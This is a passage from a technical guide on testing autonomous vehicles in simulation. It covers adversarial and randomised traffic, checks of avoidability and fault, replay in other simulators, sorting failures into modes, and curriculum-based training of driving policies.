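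These figures leave out collisions during training. Random traffic with a 39% collision rate produces about 780 collisions in 2,000 runs. If the adversary causes more than 780 during training, it is already ahead when training ends and needs no further runs to break even. This quite possibly happened in the experiment by Doreste and colleagues, where the adversaries averaged 91% over their last 100 training runs. Whether they passed 780 depends on how quickly they improved, and a tester can check by counting the collisions in the training log.

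At the other end of the table, where r is small, the calculation probably underestimates how much training the adversary needs, because it assumes that 2,000 runs are enough whatever the random rate is. The adversary's first collisions come from random actions, so they take longer to appear when r is small. A reward for getting close does not always make up for this. On the left turn in CARLA, it led the adversary away from the collisions. The tester should therefore expect T to grow as r shrinks, and allow for some training attempts that fail altogether.

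T also grows with every adversary the tester trains. If it takes ten attempts to get a good one, T is 20,000 and the break-even point in the first row rises to about 13,200 collisions. But the tester may be able to reuse one adversary in many tests of the same ego vehicle, which spreads the training over more tests, until the developers change the driving system enough to require new training.

Runs are a convenient unit, but they do not all take the same amount of time. A run that ends in a crash after three seconds uses a tenth of the simulated time of one that lasts 30 seconds. An adversary that crashes early therefore looks better when measured in simulated hours than in runs. If its network is slow to compute, as in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, it may look worse in real hours. The formula works with any of these units, provided that T, r and a all use the same one.

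The calculation also gives the 1,000th collision the same value as the first. The adversary's collisions in HighwayEnv followed two main patterns, and an engineer may need only 20 or so examples of each to repair the ego vehicle. By the time the adversary finishes training, random traffic will have produced several hundred collisions. If these include both patterns, training the adversary is useful only for finding a third pattern.

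## Deciding whether a collision shows a weakness

A simulated collision may be due to the driving system, the tester's traffic or the simulator itself. Five questions, asked in this order, help an engineer decide which collisions to act on:

1. Could the ego vehicle have avoided the collision?
2. Which vehicle caused it?
3. Could the other vehicle's behaviour occur on a real road?
4. Does the collision recur, both in the same simulator and in a different one?
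5. Is it a new failure mode or another example of a known one?

A program can largely answer the first two questions from the recorded positions and speeds, but a person usually has to look at the runs to answer the last. The same questions apply to random and adversarial traffic, because both can produce crashes that don't show a weakness in the ego vehicle.

### Searching for a way out

Suppose a car stops dead 40 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, whose brakes can manage 8 m/s². The ego vehicle's stopping distance is

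30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 m

so braking alone cannot save it. Even if it brakes instantly, it hits the car at about 16 m/s.

Steering might still avoid the crash. Without braking, the ego vehicle reaches the stopped car in 1.3 seconds, and by then it must have moved about 2 metres sideways. This takes a sideways acceleration of about 2.3 m/s², and the ego vehicle will have moved roughly one lane across by the time it straightens up. It can therefore avoid the crash if the next lane is free and it reacts at once. After a delay of 0.6 seconds, the swerve needs 7.4 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. After 0.75 seconds, it needs almost 12 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot achieve.

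Randomised traffic can produce this kind of crash. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used a random baseline in which background vehicles typically drove at a constant speed to the last point of their route and then stopped instantly. A real car at 30 m/s with the same brakes as the ego vehicle would need 56 metres to stop, so an ego vehicle 40 metres behind could start braking 1.3 seconds after it and still stop in time.

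For more complex cases, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use a program to search the ego vehicle's possible paths. The program starts half a second before the impact and calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the next time step, given its limits on steering and acceleration. It discards positions that are off the road or overlap another vehicle, then repeats the calculation from those that remain. If no path continues until shortly after the original impact, the program starts again from half a second earlier.

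The search also measures how difficult the escape was:

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| UnsafePercent | Share of the paths on the road that end in a collision |
| NarrowInv | One divided by the number of next positions available at a safe path's tightest point, averaged over the safe paths before dividing |
| MinEffort | Least total steering and acceleration on any safe path |
| CriticalTime | Latest moment before impact at which a safe path still exists |

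If 950 of 1,000 paths on the road end in a collision, UnsafePercent is 95%. If the safe paths have an average of four next positions at their tightest point, NarrowInv is 0.25. A value of 1 means that the ego vehicle had only one choice there, so the manoeuvre had to be precise. Ghodsi and colleagues also calculated the average effort over all safe paths, but this is a poor measure of difficulty because it was high in both the hardest and the easiest scenarios. In the hardest, every escape was violent, and in the easiest, the many safe paths included needlessly complicated ones.

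In one set of 630 simulations, one or two vehicles steered towards an ego vehicle controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Of these simulations, 208 ended in an accident, and an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of the accidents by acting about two seconds before impact.

However, the ideal system has an unfair advantage because the search uses the future path of every other vehicle. A real system must start to swerve without information about whether the attacker is about to turn the same way. The search also keeps the other vehicles on their recorded paths, so it may reject an escape because of a following car that would have braked, or accept one that the attacker would have blocked.

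The starting moment also matters, because if the program goes back far enough, it will nearly always find an escape, if only by having the ego vehicle hang back. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, solve this by fixing when the ego vehicle may first respond. In their braking example, the danger becomes observable when the car ahead starts to brake harder than 2 m/s² and keeps doing so for 0.4 seconds. The ego vehicle must keep to its original actions until 0.6 seconds after that point. The escape they compute still uses knowledge of the attacker's future, so they also test a fixed braking response that doesn't use it.

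A quicker check can be badly wrong at high speed. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the braking distance is about 57 metres, but an ego vehicle covers only 54 metres in two seconds at that speed. If it holds its speed, a crash into a stationary car can therefore never pass the braking part of the check. At 48 mph, the vehicle needs 37 metres to stop and covers 43 metres in two seconds. This may partly explain why 80% of the collisions counted as avoidable when the ego vehicle drove at about 48 mph, but only 40% at 60 mph. Ghazal and colleagues call the check weak evidence.

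### Which vehicle caused the collision

An avoidable collision is not necessarily the ego vehicle's fault. In one of Ghodsi and colleagues' scenarios, two vehicles try to hit the ego vehicle from behind, and it can escape only by changing lanes at the very beginning. An engineer might want the system to change lanes that early, but few people would blame it for the crash if it didn't.

Programs usually assign fault with rules about position. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses rules based on those of the nuPlan benchmark. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, but not if it is standing still. If another vehicle hits it from the side or from behind, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is the ego vehicle's fault.

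Under these rules, an ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a car that cut in 3 metres ahead and braked hard, because that car was in front. This is a good reason to check first whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision.

Position rules work well when a recorded car, which cannot brake, drives into the ego vehicle. *AETHER* (2026) compared recorded traffic with reactive traffic in the same scenes. In recorded traffic, 98% of the 200 vehicle collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault were rear-end collisions, and the ego vehicle had braked hard shortly before only 6% of them. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault by an average of 0.28 per run, but did not significantly change the number that were. A tester who has only recorded traffic can therefore remove much of the artefact by assigning fault.

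Assigning fault can also change how random and adversarial traffic compare. In AdvFuzz, a method by Lu and colleagues, background vehicles monitor the ego vehicle and select manoeuvres that might cause it to make a mistake. For example, they move into its lane if it is alongside and slow down if it is behind them. The method attributes a collision to a background vehicle if that vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, or if it was still changing lanes and the ego vehicle had stayed in its own lane for the last three seconds. It attributes every other failure to the ego vehicle, including crossing a yellow line or not reaching its destination.

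They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system for 12 hours with each method on a two-lane urban road:

| | Random speeds | AdvFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 92 | 540 |
| Caused by the ego vehicle | 5 (5.4%) | 470 (87.0%) |
| Minutes per violation caused by the ego vehicle | 145 | 1.5 |

AdvFuzz found about six times as many violations in total as random traffic did, but 94 times as many that the ego vehicle caused. The ego vehicle caused a low share of the violations in random traffic because the background vehicles ignored traffic rules and other road users. This explanation does not apply to traffic driven by IDM and MOBIL, in which the ego vehicle causes most of the crashes.

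The comparison is also slightly uneven because two of the researchers judged fault by hand for the random traffic, whereas AdvFuzz applied its own rules. When the researchers checked a sample of 268 violations, the rules had assigned fault correctly in 92% of them. But about a quarter of the violations attributed to background vehicles were the ego vehicle's fault, so a tester who discards that group without reviewing it will miss some of the ego vehicle's failures.

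The attacks were gentler when the background vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle over zones 40 metres long instead of 20, because the ego vehicle had more room to respond. Its share of the blame rose from 87% to 90%, but the number of violations fell from 540 to 143.

### Replaying the crash with a careful driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, combine avoidability and fault in one test. Their framework, CARS, trains an adversary to collide with the ego vehicle and then replays each collision. In the replay, the adversary repeats its path exactly and the ego vehicle follows its original path, but a model of a careful and competent human driver controls the ego vehicle's speed. If this driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the original crash to the tested system.

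The main reference driver, from UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with two earlier generators, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method that steers a vehicle to intercept the ego vehicle. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary exceeded a physical limit, such as 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking.

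| Method | Collisions attributed to the tested system | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |

The result depends somewhat on the choice of reference driver. For CARS, two alternative models avoided the crash in 79.7% and 97.1% of cases. All three models avoided it in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. A tester who has to defend a result to a sceptical developer might report only the collisions that all three would have avoided.

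The reference drivers can brake but not steer, so the test underestimates how many crashes were avoidable. In the example of the car that stops dead, the main reference driver would need almost 100 metres to stop, so CARS would not attribute the crash to the tested system even if the lane alongside were empty. The same limitation probably contributes to the lower figure of 57.5% on roundabouts, where many conflicts come from the side.

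Xiao and colleagues present attribution as a goal of the training, but their reward does not include it. The adversary earns points for approaching, closing in sideways and colliding, and loses points for taking time. CARS checks attribution only afterwards, by replay, so a tester could apply the same replay to collisions from any source, including randomised traffic. The high share of attributable collisions may come from the adversary's gradual approach, which leaves a careful driver time to brake.

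### Could it happen on a road?

Limits on acceleration exclude the most unrealistic behaviour, but they are easy to satisfy. A car that stays beside the ego vehicle for half a minute and then swerves into it may never exceed them.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, consider IDM and MOBIL traffic too accommodating and warn that adversarial methods often make traffic less natural by relying on altered starting conditions or hand-written goals. Their model learns from human crashes which combinations of position, heading and speed are risky, then shifts ordinary traffic towards them. A tester with access to crash records can more simply look for a real crash with a similar gap, closing speed and angle to the simulated one.

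Finding no match in recorded traffic is weak evidence that the behaviour never happens. By the rule of three, a manoeuvre missing from all of Feng and colleagues' 14,000 recorded lane changes could still make up one in 4,700 lane changes, and so happen often on a busy road network.

It makes sense to discard a collision if the other vehicle's motion was impossible, but only to lower its priority if the motion was improbable. Randomised traffic needs this check as much as adversarial traffic does. For example, a car that stops instantly at the end of its route is impossible, while a very slow driver who tailgates, which independent draws easily produce, is only improbable.

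### Running the failure again elsewhere

Repeated runs in the same simulator show whether a collision was partly luck, but they also repeat any fault in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system that stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others, on the same 70-metre road with three bends.

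The MultiSim method runs each candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the driving system does badly in both simulators, with similar results. To check the failures afterwards, its developers reran a sample of them five times each in a third simulator, and counted a failure as valid only if the system failed every time.

On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator, which Sorokin and colleagues report as a 51% gain. However, a search using only the Udacity simulator found about as many valid failures as MultiSim's best pair of simulators, along with many more invalid ones. Before the checking stage, MultiSim had also filtered out failures that occurred in only one of its two simulators, which a single-simulator search cannot do.

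When BeamNG was paired with Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid, but when it was paired with Udacity, only 55% were. The best pair took about 40% of its six-hour budget to find its first valid failure, while the single simulators took 22% to 26%. If computing time is short, it may be better to search in one simulator and replay only the failures in another.

All these tests used empty roads. Scenarios with traffic are harder to transfer, because the ego vehicle may reach the critical place a little earlier or later in the second simulator. The encounter should stay similar if each background manoeuvre starts when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance, rather than at a set time.

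A failure that does not recur in another simulator may still be real. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements between simulators arose because the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others. The tester should find out which simulated car is closer to the real one before discarding the failure.

### Sorting failures into modes

The tester should now have fewer failures, many of them near-copies. A program can group them roughly by how the traffic moved. Ghazal and colleagues give each scenario a fingerprint, which lists the planned position and speed of each of two background vehicles at six moments, with speeds in bands of 10 mph. The difference between two fingerprints is one minus the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both. If two scenarios have 12 entries each and share nine, they have 15 distinct entries, and the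 difference is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4.

However, a fingerprint describes the traffic rather than the fault. Kuutti and colleagues' adversaries exploited one fault with two different strategies, which would have very different fingerprints. So the next step is to watch a few runs from each group and look for the cause. Sorokin and colleagues checked three randomly chosen failures from each group and found that checking five made little difference.

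For AdvFuzz, two researchers independently sorted the ego vehicle's violations by behaviour and cause, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 14 types of violation across the urban road and a four-lane motorway. In one, Apollo failed to predict another car's lane change and hit the car after it moved in closely ahead. In another, Apollo stopped halfway through its own lane change without deciding whether to overtake or follow.

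Some of these types could be merged. In two of them, two background vehicles had collided, and Apollo mistook them for one car and drove into the wreck. In a third, Apollo failed to recognise that two vehicles ahead had collided, and hit them. An engineer who sorts by cause might count all three as one failure mode, because a single fix could prevent them all. Merging types can also lower the estimate of how many failure modes remain undiscovered.

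An engineer can confirm a cause by changing a single part of the system and replaying the group. If the collisions disappear when the ego vehicle receives the true positions of other vehicles instead of its own sensor data, the fault is probably in perception. If they remain, the next parts to check are prediction and planning.

### When an unlikely attack matters

An unlikely attack can expose a fault that also matters in common situations, even if critics of adversarial testing can fairly object that nobody will ever meet three cars working together to trap them. Few drivers repeatedly speed up and slow down as one of Kuutti and colleagues' adversaries did, but the fault it exposed, accelerating towards a braking car, could cause a crash at the end of any traffic jam.

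The AdvFuzz results offer some support for this defence. On the two-lane road, random traffic exposed two types of violation caused by the ego vehicle, and both were among the ten that AdvFuzz found. This evidence is weak because random traffic produced only five such violations.

A tester can examine a collision by repeating the run with a milder attack. Suppose the adversary cuts in 8 metres ahead with a closing speed of 5 m/s, and the ego vehicle hits it. The tester then tries gaps of 15, 25 and 40 metres. At 25 metres, steady braking of 0.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash, so an ego vehicle that still crashes has a fault that will matter in everyday traffic. If it crashes only at 8 metres, the fault affects a narrower range of situations.

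Ghodsi and colleagues make a different argument for pessimistic scenarios, which is that such scenarios can show which of two systems copes better even if no system can be expected to pass them all.

### What to repair first

Engineers should rank failure modes by how often they are likely to cause crashes on the road, rather than by how often they appear in the test. An ordinary lane change that the ego vehicle occasionally mishandles can therefore matter more than a contrived attack that always causes a collision.

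The severity of a crash and how easy it was to avoid also matter. CARS sorts attributable collisions by how hard the reference driver has to brake. About 36% were easy, 57% medium and 7% hard. A system that crashes when comfortable braking would have been enough probably has a basic fault, which may also appear in untested situations. Ghodsi and colleagues' measures can also be used this way, since a low UnsafePercent and a low MinEffort indicate the failures that were easiest to avoid.

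The table applies these questions to some invented collisions.

| Collision | Assessment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic: a car stops dead 40 m ahead at 30 m/s, with the next lane occupied | Unavoidable and physically impossible | Discard it and correct the traffic |
| Random traffic: a truck moves in 60 m ahead, 8 m/s slower, and the ego vehicle brakes too late | Easily avoidable, common, recurs in a second simulator | Repair first |
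| Adversarial traffic: a close cut-in makes the ego vehicle swerve into a car beside it | Avoidable by braking, rare | Try milder cut-ins; repair soon if it still swerves |
| Adversarial traffic: a car rams the ego vehicle from behind | The adversary's fault, rare | Keep as a low priority |
| Either: the ego vehicle leaves its lane in only one simulator | Cause unclear | Compare the simulated cars before changing the driving system |

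After a repair, the engineer should replay every failure in the mode. If any still end in a collision, either they have a different cause or the repair is incomplete.

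## Testing a vehicle that was trained on randomised traffic

Engineers repair hand-written driving software one failure mode at a time. Reinforcement learning does something similar before testing begins, because training makes the policy less likely to repeat behaviour that led to a crash. If the policy was trained on randomised traffic and the test draws from the same parameter ranges, training has already removed most of the failures the test could have found.

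### Why the familiar test goes well

In an invented example, a policy has to encounter a dangerous situation about 100 times to learn to handle it, and training lasts 100,000 runs. The policy therefore learns to handle any situation that comes up in at least one run in 1,000. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs appears only about ten times, which is too few. If the tester then draws 1,000 new runs from the same ranges, there is only about a 10% chance that the rare situation appears, so the policy will probably pass. In other traffic, the same situation might come up once in 100 runs, or about ten times in a test of the same length.

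If all 1,000 runs pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, but only for the traffic distribution used in training, where training had already reduced failures. Testing with new random seeds does not help much. It rules out a policy that has memorised individual runs, but the parameter ranges, driver model and road are still the same as in training.

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, measured the effect in SUMO. They trained three policies to merge from a slip road, each in a different kind of traffic. The first was fixed traffic, in which every driver had the same IDM parameters. The second was randomised traffic, in which each vehicle drew its own time gap, top speed and acceleration limits. The third came from another simulator, LimSim, in which vehicles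 near the ego vehicle compare possible paths every half second and take the best. Each policy then drove 1,000 runs in each kind of traffic. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Training traffic | Tested in fixed traffic | Tested in LimSim traffic | Tested in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.5% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| LimSim | 23.6% | 2.5% | 33.3% |
| Randomised | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

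Each policy failed least often in the traffic it had trained on. Randomised training helped, since the policy trained that way had a worst failure rate of 8.4%, compared with 44% and 33.3% for the other two. But a tester who ran it only in randomised traffic would have reported a failure rate of 0.7%, a twelfth of its rate in the fixed traffic.

This is surprising because the fixed IDM values lie exactly in the middle of the random ranges. One possible explanation is that independent draws almost never make all the drivers alike. Identical drivers keep the same gaps for a long time, and a policy used to varied traffic may wait for a gap that never opens.

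### Holding back ranges, driver models and roads

To find such failures, the tester can fix some parameters in training and vary them only in the test. The result depends on which parameters the tester chooses. Lin and colleagues retrained the merging policy several times, each time with one parameter fixed, and tested it in traffic where all of them varied. With IDM's exponent δ fixed in training, the policy failed in 0.1% of runs. With the top speed fixed, it failed in 35%, although top speeds in the test varied only between about 7.3 and 9.3 m/s. A low failure rate after fixing only δ is therefore very weak evidence that the policy can handle traffic that differs from its training.

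Combinations of parameter values are also worth holding back from training. In the three-lane motorway example, the training program could reject any car that has both a desired speed below 28 m/s and a time gap under one second. The policy would still meet slow drivers and tailgaters during training, but it would first meet a driver who is both during the test.

A held-back test can also show that a policy copes with conditions it was not trained on. Lin and colleagues trained two motorway policies at a single traffic density and tested both in denser LimSim traffic. When the arrival rate rose from 0.14 to 0.20 vehicles per second, the failure rate of the policy trained on fixed traffic rose from 1.1% to 33.5%. The failure rate of the policy trained on randomised traffic stayed at 0.1%, although its training had not varied the density either.

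Testing a vehicle against an unfamiliar driver model requires a second way of controlling the background vehicles. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy in CARLA's rule-based traffic and tested it at three intersections it had never seen. With the familiar rule-based drivers, it collided in 3% of runs, so the new roads alone caused few collisions. When a trained network controlled the background vehicles, the same policy collided in 38% to 59% of runs, depending on how hostile the network was set to be.

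The policy had learned to wait until every other vehicle had left the intersection, which is safe if the others always leave. But at the network's most helpful setting, most of the background vehicles stood still, and the policy collided in 38% of runs and timed out in another 18%.

Abouelazm and colleagues also trained a policy against the network itself, raising the difficulty as the policy improved. In rule-based traffic, this policy collided in 21% of runs, seven times as often as the waiting policy, according to their table, although they describe it as safer. It also drove faster and never ran out of time. In the most hostile traffic, the two policies collided about equally often (58% and 59%).

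Some ready-made tests change only one of these things. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses *interPlan*, which has 335 scenarios altered to differ from the usual training data, but IDM still drives the other vehicles. *Driving is a Game* (2025) instead tests one driving system in recorded, IDM and learned traffic.

### Reading the gap

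A policy may fail more often in unfamiliar traffic only because that traffic is harder. To check, the tester can run a second policy that was trained on that traffic. In Lin and colleagues' results, the policy trained on fixed traffic failed in 44% of randomised runs, while the one trained on randomised traffic failed in 0.7%. Nearly all of those runs were therefore manageable, and the gap reflects something the first policy had not learned. If both had failed in 40%, the difficulty of the traffic would be the more likely cause.

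Results from the nuPlan benchmark show the same effect of familiarity. Diffusion Planner, a system trained on recordings, scores about 90 out of 100 in recorded traffic and 83 in IDM traffic, according to *CaRL* (2025). On a set of difficult scenarios, Peng and colleagues found that Diffusion Planner scored 68.8 in IDM traffic and 75.7 in learned traffic, which imitates the human driving it was trained on. An ego vehicle driven by IDM scored 62.3 and 57.5 respectively, so neither kind of traffic was easier for both.

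Overall scores can mislead here, however. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* points out that parts of the nuPlan score reward staying close to what the recorded human driver did. The human's path becomes harder to follow as the other vehicles react more, so the score falls even if the driving is just as good. Collisions are a safer basis for comparing results across kinds of traffic.

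Held-back traffic also becomes less useful as a test the more it is reused. If engineers use its results to choose between versions of a policy, they select for good performance in that traffic, and after enough rounds it no longer tests how the policy handles unfamiliar traffic. The tester should keep one set unused until a single final test.

### Uniform sampling as a baseline for training

Researchers also use randomisation as a baseline for methods that choose a policy's training scenarios. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with CL4AD, an adaptive curriculum that keeps changing which scenarios the policy trains on. The experiments used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenarios at once on a graphics card. The scenarios came from Waymo's recordings, and "domain randomisation" here means choosing among them with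 equal probability, without randomising speeds or driver parameters.

With 1,000 training scenarios, the best curricula reached 99% success in unseen scenarios a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and cut training time by 77%. These figures imply that uniform sampling took about 1.3 billion steps and the curricula about 0.3 billion, or about 39 hours and 9 hours at the speed Koprulu and colleagues report. Choosing the scenarios added only about 1% to the computing time.

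Uniform sampling did reach a 99% success rate, so most of the difference lies in the runs it wasted on scenarios that the policy could already handle or could not yet learn from. Koprulu and colleagues show the final success rates only as curves and write that their curricula stayed above uniform sampling at every checkpoint. But once both are past 99%, the gap between them must be less than one percentage point.

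The reduction in steps was more than 55% with 10,000 scenarios and 72% with 80,000. In the largest test, a simple rule that favoured crowded scenarios did as well as the adaptive curriculum.

The 99% success rate counts a vehicle as successful if it reaches its goal, even if it hit something on the way, because collisions do not end the run. It is therefore not a measure of safety. In the unseen scenarios, the goal is only about one second of driving ahead. A single policy drives all the vehicles, so the other drivers behave just as they did in training, even though the places are new.

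In a separate evaluation of the final policies, uniform sampling produced more realistic driving than the seven curricula. It scored 0.69 for overall similarity to recorded driving, against 0.63 to 0.66 for the curricula, and the recordings themselves scored 0.83. The largest difference was in how closely the vehicles matched human drivers in staying on the road (0.90 against 0.69 to 0.80). Human drivers rarely leave the road, so the curriculum-trained policies probably left it more often. When the other vehicles followed their recordings instead, the scores for staying on the road fell to 0.80 for uniform sampling and 0.42 to 0.65 for the curricula.

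### How a curriculum scores a scenario

A curriculum needs a score for how much the policy could still learn from each scenario. One such score is regret:

regret = best achievable return − expected return of the current policy

The return is the total reward in a run, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Suppose the policy's return is 0.2 in each of two scenarios. A perfect driver could get 0.9 in the first, but only 0.2 in the second because the crash is unavoidable. The regret is the gap between the two drivers' returns, which is 0.7 in the first scenario and zero in the second, so the curriculum trains the policy on the first. An adversary rewarded only for collisions might well select the second.

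The best achievable return in a complicated scenario is unknown, so programs estimate the regret. Instead of the best achievable return, one method uses the highest return the policy has ever had in that scenario. This was the most reliable regret estimate in CL4AD, but if the policy has never avoided a certain crash, its best return so far is low and the scenario looks unsolvable even if it isn't.

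Another estimate, called learning potential, measures how wrong the network's predictions were during the run. At each step the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, γ the discount for later rewards, and V(s) and V(s′) the predicted returns before and after the step. The program adds up the later errors from each step, with decreasing weights, and averages the size of these sums. Large errors suggest that there is something left to learn. In CL4AD, this score beat uniform sampling only slightly with 1,000 scenarios. Because runs continue after a crash, each collision penalty raises the score, and the program favours scenarios full of crashes.

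A simpler score uses only the success rate p:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time in 900 scenarios and 50% of the time in another 100. Uniform sampling draws 10% of its runs from the 100 difficult scenarios, while sampling in proportion to learnability draws about 74% from them.

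CL4AD samples more cautiously, using only each scenario's rank. The probability of choosing a scenario is proportional to rank^(−1/β), so the top scenario is ten times as likely to be chosen as the hundredth when β = 2, and about three times as likely when β = 4. A small part of the probability goes to scenarios that have not been used recently, because their scores may be out of date.

### Earlier and smaller comparisons

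In MATS-Gym, an earlier framework for CARLA, domain randomisation does mean drawing parameters at random. Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, varied the ego vehicle's route through an intersection, the number of other vehicles, their target speed, and whether they kept a safe distance and obeyed traffic lights. They compared random draws with two curricula based on regret. The first repeated earlier draws that had high regret, and the second also learned which parameters to draw.

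The second curriculum began with straight routes and fewer, better-behaved vehicles. The ego vehicle's returns in training rose, partly because these scenarios were easier. In a fairer comparison on 12 held-back scenarios, all three methods performed about equally early on, and both curricula later lost less performance than random draws did. With three repetitions of 150,000 steps, this is only modest evidence for the curricula.

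*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of the random baseline, because its four sampling methods all used the same generator of adversarial traffic. The researchers trained policies on 382 Waymo recordings and adversarial versions of them, and tested the policies on 98 other recordings.

| Choice of training scenarios | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic | Steps until under 16% crashed in normal traffic |
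|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
| By a fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,000 |
| By the policy's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,000 |
| By predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

Two of the three guided methods were slower than random sampling and no safer. The third, from Mei and colleagues' own system, AlignADV, used a network to predict the policy's chance of success p in each scenario and weighted the scenario by 1 − p. Unlike learnability, this weight is highest for scenarios in which the policy always fails, so the method depends on the generator to avoid impossible ones. Mei and colleagues had trained the generator to do this, which reduced the share of scenarios that their expert driving program could not survive from about 4% to 0.1%.

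The reported 40.6% saving in training steps is relative to an older generator with random sampling. With the same generator, choosing by predicted success instead of at random saved 19%. The step counts also appear to leave out the simulations used to train the predictor. The crash rate in normal traffic fell by three percentage points, which is encouraging but uncertain, because that is about three of the 98 test scenarios and results varied by around two points between repetitions.

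*DR2L* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) was an early work that combined randomisation with adversarial selection. The ego vehicle drove on a five-lane motorway among eight cars, each with a random constant speed. The program regularly set one car's speed to the edge of its range. If the ego vehicle's average performance across ten such samples was good, the program widened the range by 0.5 m/s, and if it was poor, the program narrowed the range by 0.25 m/s. This made the traffic harder as the ego vehicle improved, without a separately trained adversary.

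Niu and colleagues then compared the DR2L policy with three others, trained on fixed easy, medium and hard ranges. The policy trained on easy ranges collided in the medium and hard tests, and the one trained on medium ranges collided in the hard test. The DR2L policy and the policy trained on hard ranges passed all three tests, though the latter drove slightly slower. But they had taken all three sets of ranges from DR2L's training, at its start and at two later points, so the DR2L policy was never tested on unfamiliar ranges.
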